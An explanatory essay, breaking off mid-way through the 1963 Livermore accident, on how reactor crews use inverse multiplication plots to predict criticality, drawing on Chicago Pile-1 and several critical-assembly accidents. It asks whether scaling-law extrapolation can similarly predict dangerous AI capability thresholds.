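# Inverse multiplication plots in reactor startup as a model for predicting dangerous AI thresholds

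## How an inverse multiplication plot works, and the AI question put to it

Reactor crews use an inverse multiplication plot, or 1/M plot, to predict the point where a nuclear chain reaction will start to sustain itself. The crew loads fuel or withdraws control rods in steps. After each step they count neutrons, plot the inverse of the count rate, and extend a straight line through the latest points down to zero. The line meets zero at the predicted threshold, so the crew has a prediction before the reactor gets there. Enrico Fermi's group used the method in 1942 to predict the layer at which Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, would start. Crews at the US critical experiments centre in Nevada still assemble fissile material in a similar way, according to Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. Students at Sandia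 National Laboratories in New Mexico learn the method by using it. Ward (2025), in *Overcoming Obstacles*, counts over 500 students in 14 years of courses.

Developers of artificial intelligence also move towards thresholds in steps. They train each new model with more computation than the last, and some have defined levels of dangerous ability at which they would have to add safeguards or stop. They would benefit greatly from knowing how much computation it takes to reach such a level before anyone trains a model that does. Whether a curve through earlier models can predict this depends on whether the reasons for trusting the reactor curve also apply to AI.

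### Why a subcritical pile settles at a steady level

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, a process called fission, and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons leak out of the fuel, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. Below 1 the reactor is subcritical and needs an outside source of neutrons to keep the reaction going. Above 1 it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

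Almost anything about the arrangement can change k. A bigger lump of fuel has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons escape. Water raises k in many designs by slowing neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium more readily. Control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers k.

Left alone, a chain in a subcritical pile dies out: at k = 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, then 729. Crews therefore put a neutron source in or beside the fuel, a small object that emits neutrons at a constant rate. Now the population doesn't die, and it doesn't grow for ever either. A laboratory manual from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, Zsolnay, in *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, derives the level from a geometric series. Let the source add S neutrons in each generation. At any moment the pile holds the S neutrons that have just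 arrived, plus Sk descendants of the S that arrived one generation ago, plus Sk² descendants of those from two generations ago, and so on. After n generations the total is

N = S(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = S(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

For any k below 1 the term kⁿ shrinks towards nothing as n grows, which leaves

N = S/(1 − k)

With a source of 100 neutrons per generation, the pile settles at 200 neutrons when k is 0.5, at 1,000 when k is 0.9 and at 10,000 when k is 0.99. The subcritical multiplication, M, is the factor by which fission multiplies the population that the source alone would give, so M = 1/(1 − k).

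At the threshold, where k is exactly 1, every term in the same series equals S, so the total after n generations is nS, which grows linearly without limit. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2016) describe a test based on this behavior. If the count rate levels off, the assembly is subcritical; if it climbs in a straight line, the assembly is exactly critical; if it climbs faster and faster, the assembly is supercritical. On its own, this test detects criticality only once the assembly has reached it, but a crew wants to know several steps earlier.

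### Why crews plot the inverse

Plotting M itself does not help much, because M goes to infinity as k approaches 1. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) points out that there is no value of M at which the reactor clearly becomes critical. A crew watching the curve bend upwards can tell that the reactor is nearing criticality, but not where on the plot it will become critical.

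Turning the fraction over removes the difficulty:

1/M = 1 − k

Inverse multiplication falls as k rises and reaches zero exactly when k reaches 1. Infinite multiplication, which can't be plotted directly, therefore appears as a point on the horizontal axis. If each added fuel element raises k by the same amount, the points lie on a straight line, and any two of them determine where it meets the axis.

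A crew cannot measure M directly, though. What they have is a count rate from a detector, and Hutchinson and colleagues write that rate as a product of four things: the strength of the source, M, the efficiency of the detector, and the share of the surrounding space that the detector covers. The crew seldom knows the source strength, and the detector terms are awkward too. So they take a reference count rate, CR₀, before the first step, and divide it by the current count rate, CR, after each later one. Everything that stayed the same between the two counts cancels:

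CR₀/CR = M₀/M = (1 − k)/(1 − k₀)

Here k₀ is the value of k at the reference count. The ratio equals the true 1/M multiplied by a constant, 1/(1 − k₀), which stretches the vertical axis but doesn't move the zero, because zero times any constant is zero. *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia* (Harms, 2011) gives a worked case in which k rises from 0.90 to 0.95. M rises from 10 to 20 and the true 1/M falls from 0.1 to 0.05, while the ratio that the crew plots falls from 1 to 0.5. Both lines reach zero at the same place. A crew can therefore find the threshold without knowing k, M or S at any point.

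The formula also gives operators a rule they can apply in their heads. When the count rate doubles, 1 − k has halved, so the reactor is half as far from critical. In a DOE example, the rate goes from 42 to 83 counts per second as k goes from 0.9901 to 0.9950. The next doubling takes only half as large an increase in k. The rule also shows the danger of equal steps. Starting at k = 0.90, an addition that raises k by 0.05 doubles the count rate, which looks mild, but a second addition of the same size makes the reactor critical.

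Distance here means distance in k, which need not match distance in kilograms. *The Pajarito Site Operating Procedures for the Los Alamos Critical Experiments Facility* (Malenfant, 1991) equates an M of 10 in a compact metal assembly with about 75% of the critical mass, and an M of 100 with about 97.5%. At an M of 10, k is already 0.9. These figures fit a k that grows roughly with the radius of the lump, so each added kilogram raises k by less than the one before. The inverse plot then falls steeply at first and flattens out, and a straight line through early points reaches zero at too low a mass.

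### A worked example with control rods

The DOE handbook gives readings for a reactor whose crew withdraws control rods two inches at a time. The last column below, added to the handbook's figures, comes from extending a line through each point and the one before it.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | CR₀/CR | Criticality predicted at (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
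| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

DOE reads a critical position of about 13 inches from the whole plot. Every pair of points from the second onwards agrees, so a crew at four inches can already predict the position correctly, nine inches before reaching it. The first pair predicts 22 inches, because two inches of withdrawal raised the count rate by only a tenth and the line through those points is nearly flat. This is a late-side error, which puts the threshold beyond its true position, and a crew that relied on it would withdraw the rods past criticality. Reactor texts call such an error nonconservative. They call an early-side error, which puts the threshold too soon, conservative because it only makes the crew take some extra steps. The first pair is probably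 wrong because the tip of a fully inserted rod sits at the edge of the core, where neutrons are scarce, so its first inches of travel have little effect.

The first two counts are accurate and the arithmetic is correct, so the error shows up only at the third reading. This is why crews take many small steps, even though two large ones would be enough in theory.

### Step, wait, count, plot, predict

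Fuel loading at Sandia follows a fixed cycle, which Harms lays out. The crew places fuel rods in an empty tank and leaves the room. They flood the tank with water and raise the control rod, which brings the assembly to the most reactive state it can reach with that much fuel, and then they count. Afterwards they drain the tank, drop the safety rods, calculate the next addition and go back in. (The laboratory boils its access rule down to fuel, water and people, of which the room may hold any two.) The calculation takes the line through the last two points, finds where it meets zero, and goes half of the way there:

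next loading = (current loading + predicted critical loading)/2

In one run the crew began with 836 rods and a k of about 0.95. At 895 rods the inverse count rate on one detector had fallen to 0.66 of its starting value, which gave a predicted critical loading of 1,011 rods. The crew then loaded to 950 rods, just short of the halfway point of 953. The next six predictions were 1,033, 1,054, 1,056, 1,056, 1,059 and 1,058 rods. All seven predictions were below the true critical loading of about 1,060 rods. At the last count, with 1,055 rods loaded, the count rate was a hundred times its starting value.

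The method is the same when operators withdraw control rods instead of adding fuel. In Zsolnay's instructions, the Budapest reactor starts deeply subcritical, with the source on one side of the core and the detector on the other. Students record a reference count, pull the manual control rod out by 100 millimetres, wait for a steady reading and plot the first two points. After that, they move the rod by only a third or a quarter of the distance to criticality that the latest line predicts.

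Laboratories set the fraction in their own procedures, and it varies between them. The American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), justifies working in steps on the grounds that crews often cannot determine the right control settings beforehand, since finding them is the purpose of the experiment. Malenfant calls the requirements of an earlier edition "rather general", and his Los Alamos procedures give specific limits. No step may reduce the inverse multiplication by more than a factor of two. When crews bring two parts of an assembly together for the first time, no step may cover more than half of the remaining increment to criticality. At least two counters must be in use.

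The handbook example shows how much room for error these fractions leave. Under Sandia's half-way rule, a crew at two inches with a prediction of 22 would pull the rods to 12 inches, which is still subcritical by about one inch. The Budapest fractions would take them to somewhere between 7 and 9 inches. The move to 12 inches would far exceed the Los Alamos limit, cutting the inverse count rate by a factor of nine instead of the permitted two, but the crew would find that out only from the next count. A cautious fraction can thus keep the reactor subcritical even when the prediction is much too late, though it does not remove the error. Half is about the largest fraction that would have worked here.

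Predictions also get better as M grows. During the Second World War, Los Alamos had too little enriched uranium to make a bare sphere critical, so physicists measured M on smaller spheres, starting with one of 525 grams. Hutchinson and colleagues later used those data to estimate the critical mass from each set of measurements. The estimates vary widely for the smallest spheres and converge towards the modern value of about 46 kilograms as the spheres get larger. This is because, far below the threshold, even a small error in M greatly changes the critical mass that the extrapolated line predicts.

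Predictions have since also come from calculation. *The Method to Predict First Critical Core Loading for Nuclear Reactors* (2020) simulated the 1979 loading of a research reactor in Istanbul. The crew had reached criticality with 62 fuel elements, and the simulation gave the same number.

### How long to wait

The formula N = S/(1 − k) holds only after the population has settled, and settling takes longer the closer k is to 1. After n generations the population has reached a fraction 1 − kⁿ of its final level. Reaching 95% therefore takes ln(0.05)/ln(k) generations, which is about 28 at k = 0.9, 300 at k = 0.99 and 3,000 at k = 0.999.

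A generation lasts a small fraction of a second in most assemblies, but a few neutrons emerge seconds or minutes after the fission that produced them, and the crew has to wait for those as well. DOE puts the usual wait at one to two minutes, longer near criticality. Malenfant requires at least 30 seconds at each step of a first closure. If the crew counts too early, the measured rate is too low and its inverse too high, so the line reaches zero too far out and the crew expects criticality later than it will occur. This error is largest near the threshold, where it is most dangerous.

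*Procedure for Critical Experiment*, the written procedure for the first start of the Raleigh Reactor, a small liquid-fuelled reactor in North Carolina, treats this stage separately. The operators expect a critical mass of 715 grams. They add uranium solution in portions, first 400 grams and then 100 at a time, and extrapolate after each one. Once they are within 5% of the critical mass, they instead withdraw the control rod slowly, stopping often and waiting until they can tell whether the rising neutron level will reach a plateau or keep climbing. As a check, they pull the neutron source away. If the neutron level drops, the reactor is still subcritical.

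Neutrons arrive at random, so a short count can also mislead. Malenfant and Paxton (1980), in *Technical Specifications for the Pajarito Site Critical Experiments Facility*, limit the standard deviation of each count to 5%, which requires detecting about 400 neutrons.

### Five conditions

The method gives a trustworthy warning while five conditions hold.

1. **Theory fixes what the reading does at the threshold.** The inverse count rate goes to zero at criticality in every reactor, whatever its fuel or shape. A crew knows the end point of the curve before taking the first count, and has only to find where along the axis it lies.

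2. **The reading tracks k.** The source and the detector's view must stay constant, and the detector must respond mainly to neutrons from the fuel that is approaching criticality. At Dampierre 4, a French power reactor, the detectors in 2001 were too far from the fuel that mattered. The k in question must also be that of the reactor in its most reactive state. Sandia's slides give calculated values for the assembly with its tank dry and its control and safety elements lowered: k is 0.139 with 12 fuel rods in place and 0.140 with 1,136. Water and raised elements take the full load to 0.999. A crew that counted only in the dry tank would see almost no trend at all.

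3. **Only the control variable changes k.** The control variable is whatever the crew raises step by step, such as fuel or rod position. Malenfant warns that a lump of metal within the limit for hand assembly can still go supercritical if someone drops it in a tub of water, and no plot against mass would have shown that coming. One control variable may also act in two ways. In a demonstration that Harms describes, a crew pushed two halves of a core together under water, one row at a time. The inverse count rate fell from 1 to 0.05 as the gap shrank from six rows to three, and the line pointed to criticality at 2.7 rows. At two rows the inverse rate had gone up again, because closing the gap had also squeezed out the water that slowed the neutrons. The predicted threshold was not there.

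4. **The reading settles before the next step.** Otherwise each point understates how far the reactor has come.

5. **Each step is smaller than the predicted distance left.** A perfect prediction is no use to a crew whose next step is larger than the gap. The fraction also has to allow for the prediction being wrong.

Even so, crews do not rely only on the plot. They work from outside the room, and automatic safety devices shut the assembly down if radiation rises too far. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that the society's standard requires each device to be able to shut the assembly down on its own.

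### What would fill each role for AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training consists of changing those numbers, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting text. Training compute is the total number of calculations that this takes. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and it falls as training improves the model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to compute, data or model size. A common form is

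L = E + A/C^α

where L is loss, C is training compute, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon is a typical example.

Some parts of the plot have obvious counterparts in AI. Training compute looks like a control variable, because developers choose it and raise it from one model to the next. Loss, or the score on a test, looks like a detector reading. A scaling law serves as the straight line, extrapolating from the readings of small models to a larger one.

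It is much harder to find an AI equivalent of the zero point. In the formula above, loss flattens out towards E without reaching zero, and the formula doesn't identify a value of L at which a model becomes able to help with a weapon. A developer could predict the next model's loss to several decimal places and still not know what the model will be able to do. A test score is a closer measure of dangerous ability, but someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous, and no theory comparable to 1/M = 1 − k predicts how the score will change as it approaches that level. For most abilities, no known quantity corresponds to k. AI that speeds up AI research may be an exception, since each improvement could help to cause the next, which is at least the kind of process a multiplication factor describes.

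Whether test scores track ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model tested with clumsy instructions and no tools is somewhat like Sandia's fuel in the dry tank, where twelve rods and a thousand look alike. Elicitation also affects whether a score has settled. A finished model's weights don't change, but people keep finding better ways to use it for months, so a score from the week of release may be like a count taken too early. In a reactor, counting too early makes the predicted threshold later than the real one, and the same would be true here.

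From one model to the next, a developer usually changes the data and training methods as well as compute, and may give the finished model more time to work on each problem. Any of these other changes can raise ability at constant compute, just as the tub of water raises k at constant mass.

The size of the next step depends on the scale used to measure the remaining distance. Suppose that readings from models of up to 10²⁵ calculations somehow pointed to a dangerous threshold at 10²⁷. On an ordinary scale, going half of the remaining distance means a next model of about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, fifty times the last one. On the logarithmic scale that scaling laws normally use, it means 10²⁶, ten times the last one. For fuel rods the choice of scale hardly arises, because the theory already relates k to the fuel in the tank. An AI developer would have to know which scale the danger follows to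 work out what half of the distance is.

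## Chicago Pile-1, 1942: predicting the critical layer

Enrico Fermi's group had no earlier reactor to learn from, so they had to find their reactor's threshold by measuring as they built it. They started stacking Chicago Pile-1 on 16 November 1942, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. They had meant to build it in a forest outside the city, but labour trouble delayed the work there. Anderson recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Arthur Compton, the project's director, approved the squash court after hearing Fermi's safety analysis. Compton's one reservation was that something unforeseen might release radiation in the middle of a large city.

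Workers built Chicago Pile-1 by stacking some 40,000 graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick. Every second layer held lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, as water does in many later reactors. The planned shape was a sphere 26 feet across and about 75 layers high, with the best materials near the centre. The control variable was the number of completed layers.

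*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report that stayed secret until 1951, describes two detectors. One was a foil of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. Each night the crew left a foil as close as they could to the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured its radioactivity. They placed the foil higher as the pile grew and its centre rose, so it was always near where neutrons were densest. The other detector was a boron trifluoride counter, a gas-filled tube that registers neutrons directly. It sat in a slot 43 inches above the floor, and the crew read it often as a check on the foil.

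### Why Fermi divided the squared radius by the activity

The simple inverse plot assumes a neutron source of constant strength. Fermi's group added no separate source, because uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, and these were enough to measure. Each new layer of uranium therefore strengthened the source, so the foil's activity, A, would have risen as the pile grew even if the pile could not have become critical at any size.

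Fermi solved this by comparing the pile with a hypothetical one, made of a uranium and graphite lattice in which k would be exactly 1 if the lattice were infinite. Any finite pile of this lattice loses some neutrons through its surface, so it stays subcritical at every size. Inside it, each neutron replaces itself on average, so a chain of neutrons continues until its members escape. Because neutrons move at random, the time they take to escape grows as the square of the pile's radius. The neutron density at the centre grows in the same way, so R²/A stays constant.

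In a better lattice, where k would be above 1 at infinite size, A grows faster than R² and the ratio falls. As the pile approaches critical size, A grows without limit while R is still only a few metres, so R²/A goes to zero. The plot therefore has the same fixed end point as the ordinary 1/M plot, but it removes most of the growth in A that comes only from the pile getting bigger.

One complication was that an unfinished sphere has no single radius. Fermi drew each stage of the pile, matched it by eye to a flattened ellipsoid with semi-axes a, b and c, and calculated an effective radius from

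3/R² = 1/a² + 1/b² + 1/c²

The first four columns below reproduce selected rows from Fermi's table. The last two, which are not Fermi's, come from extending a straight line through each row and the one above it, first for R²/A and then for a plain inverse count, 1/A.

| Layers completed | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | Effective radius, R (cm) | R²/A | Critical layer predicted from R²/A | Critical layer predicted from 1/A |
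|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | – | – |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 47.5 | 29.0 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 49.5 | 41.1 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 55.8 | 55.7 |

Fermi drew a curve through all his points, and it reached zero at about the 56th layer. Both sets of straight lines also converge on that layer, but those from the plain inverse count do so much later. At layer 25, the inverse count would have predicted criticality after only four more layers, when the pile needed 31. This is because dividing by A alone counts the extra source neutrons as extra multiplication.

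Every prediction in the table was too early, which is the safe direction for an error. This has to do with the shape of the pile. Between layers 15 and 25, each layer added about seven centimetres to the effective radius, but towards the top, where the sphere was closing in, each added only four. Later layers therefore had less effect, so the curve flattened and lines drawn through early points reached zero too soon. The control rods in the previous section had the opposite geometry. Their first step had too little effect, so the first prediction was late.

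The selected rows also make the data look smoother than they were. Fermi's full table has readings at layers 19 and 23, with R²/A at 320 and 294, and a line through those two points reaches zero at layer 68, which is 12 layers too late. A small change in one reading is enough to cause an error this large. If the foil at layer 23 had given 128 counts a minute instead of 119, the line would have reached zero at layer 46. Readings only four layers apart, this far from the threshold, are too close together to give a reliable slope. A crew that trusted the prediction of 68 and went half of the remaining way would still have stopped at layer 45, comfortably subcritical, and by then later readings would have corrected the prediction.

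### What the small piles had predicted

Fermi also had a forecast that didn't depend on the pile itself. Over the previous months his group had built smaller test columns called exponential piles, 29 of them by the count in Reed (2020), *Piles of piles*. Each was a block of graphite and uranium, typically eight feet square and about eleven feet high, with a neutron source near the bottom, and was far too small to become critical. The neutron density fell exponentially with height, and the group could judge the quality of a lattice from the rate of the fall, because the density falls more slowly in a lattice that produces more neutrons.

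An appendix to Fermi's report gives the calculation. If the column is a centimetres wide and the density falls by a factor of e every b centimetres, then for k close to 1

k∞ = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where k∞ is the multiplication factor the lattice would have at infinite size, with no leakage, and L measures how far a neutron travels between birth and absorption. The term in a accounts for neutrons that leak out of the sides. In one column the effective width was 257 centimetres, b was 64.5 and L² was 666, which gives a k∞ of 1.039.

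Much of the work went into getting k∞ above 1. The first column, at Columbia University in New York, gave about 0.87. Reed traces how k∞ rose as purer uranium and graphite arrived, reaching 0.918 with the second column and first exceeding 1 with the ninth. By November 1942 the group had measured 1.03 and 1.04 for the two oxide lattices that went into Chicago Pile-1, and 1.07 for the metal lattice.

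A sphere becomes critical when its radius reaches

R = πL/√(k∞ − 1)

so these numbers imply a critical size. The trouble is that the formula depends on k∞ − 1, a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. After the start-up Fermi averaged the lattices according to how much each contributed to the pile as built. Put into the formula, his average from the small columns gives a critical radius of 367 centimetres, while the pile had an effective radius of about 355. Fermi concluded that the columns had understated k∞ by 0.003 or 0.004. An error of about a third of one percent in k∞ had thus become 3% in the radius, which at four centimetres a layer is about three layers.

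The plan was off by much more than that. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. That fits Fermi's figures of 57 layers built and about 75 planned. But the whole gap can't fairly be attributed to the small columns. Smyth calls the design deliberately generous. It included an outer shell of plain graphite a foot thick, and Anderson recalls that a large delivery of good uranium metal from Iowa arrived well into construction and led the group to change the plan at once.

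The designers estimated generously because they worried that the pile would never become critical. They had even ordered a square balloon to enclose it so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, though they never needed to. Assuming a low k∞ is cautious if the worry is failure, but for safety it is a late-side error, because the pile can become critical before the predicted layer. Anderson recalls that Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a chain reaction, joked about this difference. Fermi's idea of being conservative was to play down the chance that the reaction would work, while Szilard's was to assume that it would and take precautions.

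Readings from the pile itself corrected this early. *The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982) reports that measurements taken before the structure was half complete showed that the critical size would be smaller than the design assumed. In the table, the straight line already pointed to a threshold below layer 50 by layer 25, a third of the planned height. The small columns were still essential, because without them nobody would have known which lattice to build or whether any amount of it would go critical, but the crew could not have used them to predict which night to stop.

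### Cadmium strips and the last night

The crew relied on cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, rather than the plot to keep the pile subcritical while they stacked bricks. Well before the predicted layer, they slid cadmium strips into slots through the pile. Any one strip could hold the finished pile below critical. Only Anderson and Walter Zinn, who ran the day shift, had keys to the padlocks on the strips.

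The strips would have distorted the readings, as the dry tank did at Sandia, so once a day the crew took them out, with precautions, and measured the pile. They put the strips back before adding more graphite. A bad prediction could therefore have surprised them only during the daily check, when they were watching the counters.

Anderson's shift finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December. As usual, they removed every strip but one and took a count. The count showed that the pile would become critical if they removed the last strip. Fermi had foreseen the temptation to do so and had made Anderson promise to lock everything and go to bed, which Anderson did. More than twenty years later, in an interview about the project, he told Groueff that experiments are very rarely so completely understood. By then his memory of the details had faded, and he thought the last layer was the 51st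 or 53rd, but the nightly readings support his main point.

The next day Fermi repeated the approach, this time varying the position of the last cadmium rod instead of the number of layers. George Weil pulled the rod out by a foot or six inches at a time. After each move the neutron count rose and levelled off, and Fermi used the reading to calculate on a slide rule where the next one would settle. At one point he showed the onlookers where the pen would stop on the chart, and it stopped there. Anderson admitted to Groueff that some of this was for show, but it also tested the method, because each forecast could have failed in front of forty people. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked for another foot and told Compton that this time the line would not level off.

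### Why the reaction grew slowly

With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006, roughly one layer's worth beyond the threshold. Fermi found that the intensity then doubled about once a minute. The first run lasted 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

A minute is a surprisingly long doubling time. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron population doubles in ln(2)/0.0006 generations, or about 1,150. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, and if all of them did, doubling would take little more than a second. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed, emitted only when a fission fragment decays. These delayed neutrons raised the average length of a generation to about a twentieth of a second, and so the doubling time to about a minute. They count towards k like any others, as *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains, and the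 population in a pile that is only just supercritical cannot grow without them, so it grows slowly enough to control.

Closer to the threshold, the intensity changed even more slowly. With one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, it took hours to change much. Operators could hold the pile steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure. The engineers had built an automatic regulator for this but hardly used it. Fermi noted that the count also took a long time to settle just below the threshold.

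People often leave out this slow growth when they retell the story in arguments about AI that speeds up AI research. The growth was slow because k was only slightly above 1. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed. If k exceeds 1 by more than that fraction, the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, can sustain the growth without the delayed ones, and the doubling time drops to a fraction of a second. Chicago Pile-1 had a k of 1.0006, which exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that fraction.

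## Four critical-assembly accidents, 1952 to 1968

After the war, physicists kept using Fermi's approach on critical assemblies, which are arrangements of fissile material built mainly to measure when they become critical. Crews ran thousands of these experiments, most without trouble. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 33 accidents at such facilities. In four of them, at Los Alamos, Vinča, Livermore and Chelyabinsk-70, people who knew the method well still went past the threshold, and a different part of the method failed each time.

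Physicists give the size of such an accident as a number of fissions. Ten thousand trillion fissions (10¹⁶) release about 300 kilojoules, nearly enough to bring a litre of tap water to the boil. The danger to people comes from the neutrons and gamma rays, and seldom from the heat.

### Los Alamos, 1952: nobody drew the plot

Jemima was a cylinder of highly enriched uranium plates, each about 27 centimetres across and 8 millimetres thick. Six plates lay on a hydraulic lift and the others on a support above, and the crew raised the lift from a control room a quarter of a mile away. They had already closed the gap with three and then four plates on the upper stack, measuring the multiplication each time. On 18 April 1952 they added a fifth, bringing the total to eleven plates and 92.4 kilograms.

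The laboratory's report, *Neutron Burst from a Cylindrical Untamped Oy Assembly* (Mallary, Hansen and colleagues, 1952), gives enough data to reconstruct the plot they should have drawn. Each plate weighed 8.4 kilograms, and every 1.67 kilograms lowered 1/M by 0.01, so each plate lowered it by 0.050. The investigators' measurements after the accident imply that 1/M was about 0.087 with nine plates and 0.037 with ten. The eleventh plate would therefore take it below zero. A line through the two points reaches zero at about 90 kilograms, roughly three quarters of the way through that plate.

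The crew had the readings they needed, but two people independently calculated from them whether the next plate was safe, and both made the same mistake. Regulations also required a graph, which nobody drew. McLaughlin and colleagues write that a graph shows clearly that the crew should not have assembled eleven plates. It would have been a better check than the second calculation, because two people doing the same calculation can make the same mistake. The crew had only two points, and a straight line fits any two points, so the graph couldn't have tested the readings themselves. But it would have shown where the line met the axis, which was all the crew needed to know.

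The plates were also too big for the margin left before criticality. Under the half-way rule that Sandia uses, the next addition would have been about 3 kilograms, little more than a third of a plate. Even the step from nine plates to ten had cut 1/M by a factor of 2.4, more than the factor of two that later Los Alamos procedures allow.

The crew also closed the gap between the stacks in steps as the lift rose, which gave them a second chance to predict criticality. They last paused with the stacks 6 to 8 millimetres apart. Tests after the accident showed that the assembly became critical at a gap of 2.9 millimetres, and that near this point 1/M fell by 0.01 for every 2.2 millimetres of closure. If that slope also held a little further out, 1/M at the last pause was about 0.02. A plot of 1/M against the gap would then have put criticality at about 3 millimetres, before the stacks touched.

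The automatic safety system could not have prevented the accident. It needed 0.3 seconds to start separating the stacks, and at full speed the lift could cover the distance from criticality to contact in about the same time. The uranium heated up and expanded, which lowered k and limited the burst until the safety system pulled the stacks apart. The burst totaled 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions and warmed the metal by an average of 38°C. Nobody was hurt, and four days later the crew stacked the same plates again for tests.

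### Vinča, 1958: the counters had reached their maximum

The operators at the Boris Kidrič Institute in Vinča, near Belgrade, already knew their reactor's threshold. The reactor, called RB, was a tank holding 208 rods of natural uranium. They controlled it by pumping in heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. In the first measurements that year, the reactor had become critical when the water was 177.6 centimetres deep.

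On 15 October six people were working beside the unshielded tank. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, they were measuring the neutrons that uranium emits by itself, at several water levels below critical. McLaughlin and colleagues report that after the water was raised for the last time, two of the three neutron counters levelled off at a higher value, as they had after earlier steps. The third behaved erratically, so the crew disconnected it. Five to eight minutes later, one of them smelled ozone, a gas that radiation produces in air, and realised that the reactor was supercritical. The two steady counters had saturated, so they stayed at their maximum reading while the power kept rising.

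A simple model shows how saturation affects an inverse plot. After registering a neutron, a counter needs a short recovery time, τ, during which it misses any others. If it registers c neutrons per second, it is blocked for a fraction cτ of each second. With neutrons arriving at a true rate r, it therefore registers

c = r(1 − cτ)

which rearranges to

1/c = 1/r + τ

Far below criticality, r is small, so 1/r is large and τ makes no visible difference. Closer to criticality, τ raises the points on the inverse plot above their true values, and a line through them reaches zero beyond the true critical point. Past criticality, r keeps growing and 1/r approaches zero, but c never exceeds 1/τ. For example, a counter with a recovery time of 100 microseconds can't register more than 10,000 neutrons a second.

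A saturated counter also gives a steady reading, which looks the same as the reading from a safe reactor, where the count levels off after each step. A counter that had failed and dropped to zero would have been much less dangerous, because somebody would have noticed. The agreement between the two steady counters was not evidence of safety, since both were saturated. An AI benchmark similarly hides further progress once every new model scores close to 100%.

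*Estimation of Doses Received by Operators in the 1958 RB Reactor Accident* (Pešić, 2012), the institute's later reconstruction, puts more emphasis on the pump. To raise the water, the operators set a metal pin at the level they wanted and started the pump. When the water touched the pin, it closed a circuit and moved the needle of an ammeter on the control desk. An operator was then supposed to switch the pump off, but nobody noticed the ammeter that day.

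| Seconds after the pump started | Water level (cm) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | Power is a quarter of a milliwatt |
| 48 | 177 | Water reaches the pin, but the pump keeps running |
| 84 | 178.5 | Reactor becomes critical |
| 192 | 183 | Water reaches its highest level |
| 306 | 183 | Ozone becomes strong enough to smell, by a rough estimate |
| 433 | 183 | Operators shut the reactor down, after a peak of 2.5 megawatts |

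These two accounts differ over whether the crew meant to raise the water as far as they did, but they are otherwise reasonably compatible. The missed ammeter, which Pešić treats as the primary cause, explains how the water got too high. Saturation explains why the counters gave no warning for the next several minutes. The planned step would have covered a little more than half of the remaining distance and left the reactor subcritical, so a better prediction of the threshold would not have prevented the accident.

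The instruments could not track the rise in power that followed. Each rate meter covered a factor of 100,000, while the power rose by a factor of ten billion. One survivor later recalled that he first suspected a counting device was giving wrong values and asked a colleague to fetch a spare from the next room. The institute's own report, *The Accident with the Zero Power Reactor on October 15, 1958*, states that the alarm and the automatic shutdown, which could have shown whether the device was wrong, were not working. The design did not prevent anyone from running the reactor without them.

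Operators can test a counter whose reading is steady by deliberately changing the neutron level. Before loading fuel into the Raleigh Reactor, the staff repeated their counts to see whether each instrument was stable, and recorded how it responded when they brought a neutron source close. The crew at Vinča could have drained a few centimetres of water to see whether the count dropped, as it would in a subcritical reactor, or stayed the same because the counter was saturated.

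Doctors in Paris treated all six people, five of them with bone-marrow grafts, which were then experimental. One of the five died.

### Livermore, 1963: the metal moved after the count

Kathren's *The 1963 Livermore Criticality Accident Revisited* describes an assembly of three hollow cylinders of enriched uranium, one inside another, at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. The central part stood on a lift. The outer rings rested on a fixed platform, surrounded by beryllium, which reflects escaping neutrons back into the uranium. The crew raised the central part a little at a time and, with working instruments, carefully measured the multiplication after each step.

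Seven measurements went as expected. The eighth lift also looked normal until the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical. The crew heard a bang and saw on the television screen that the uranium was melting and burning.

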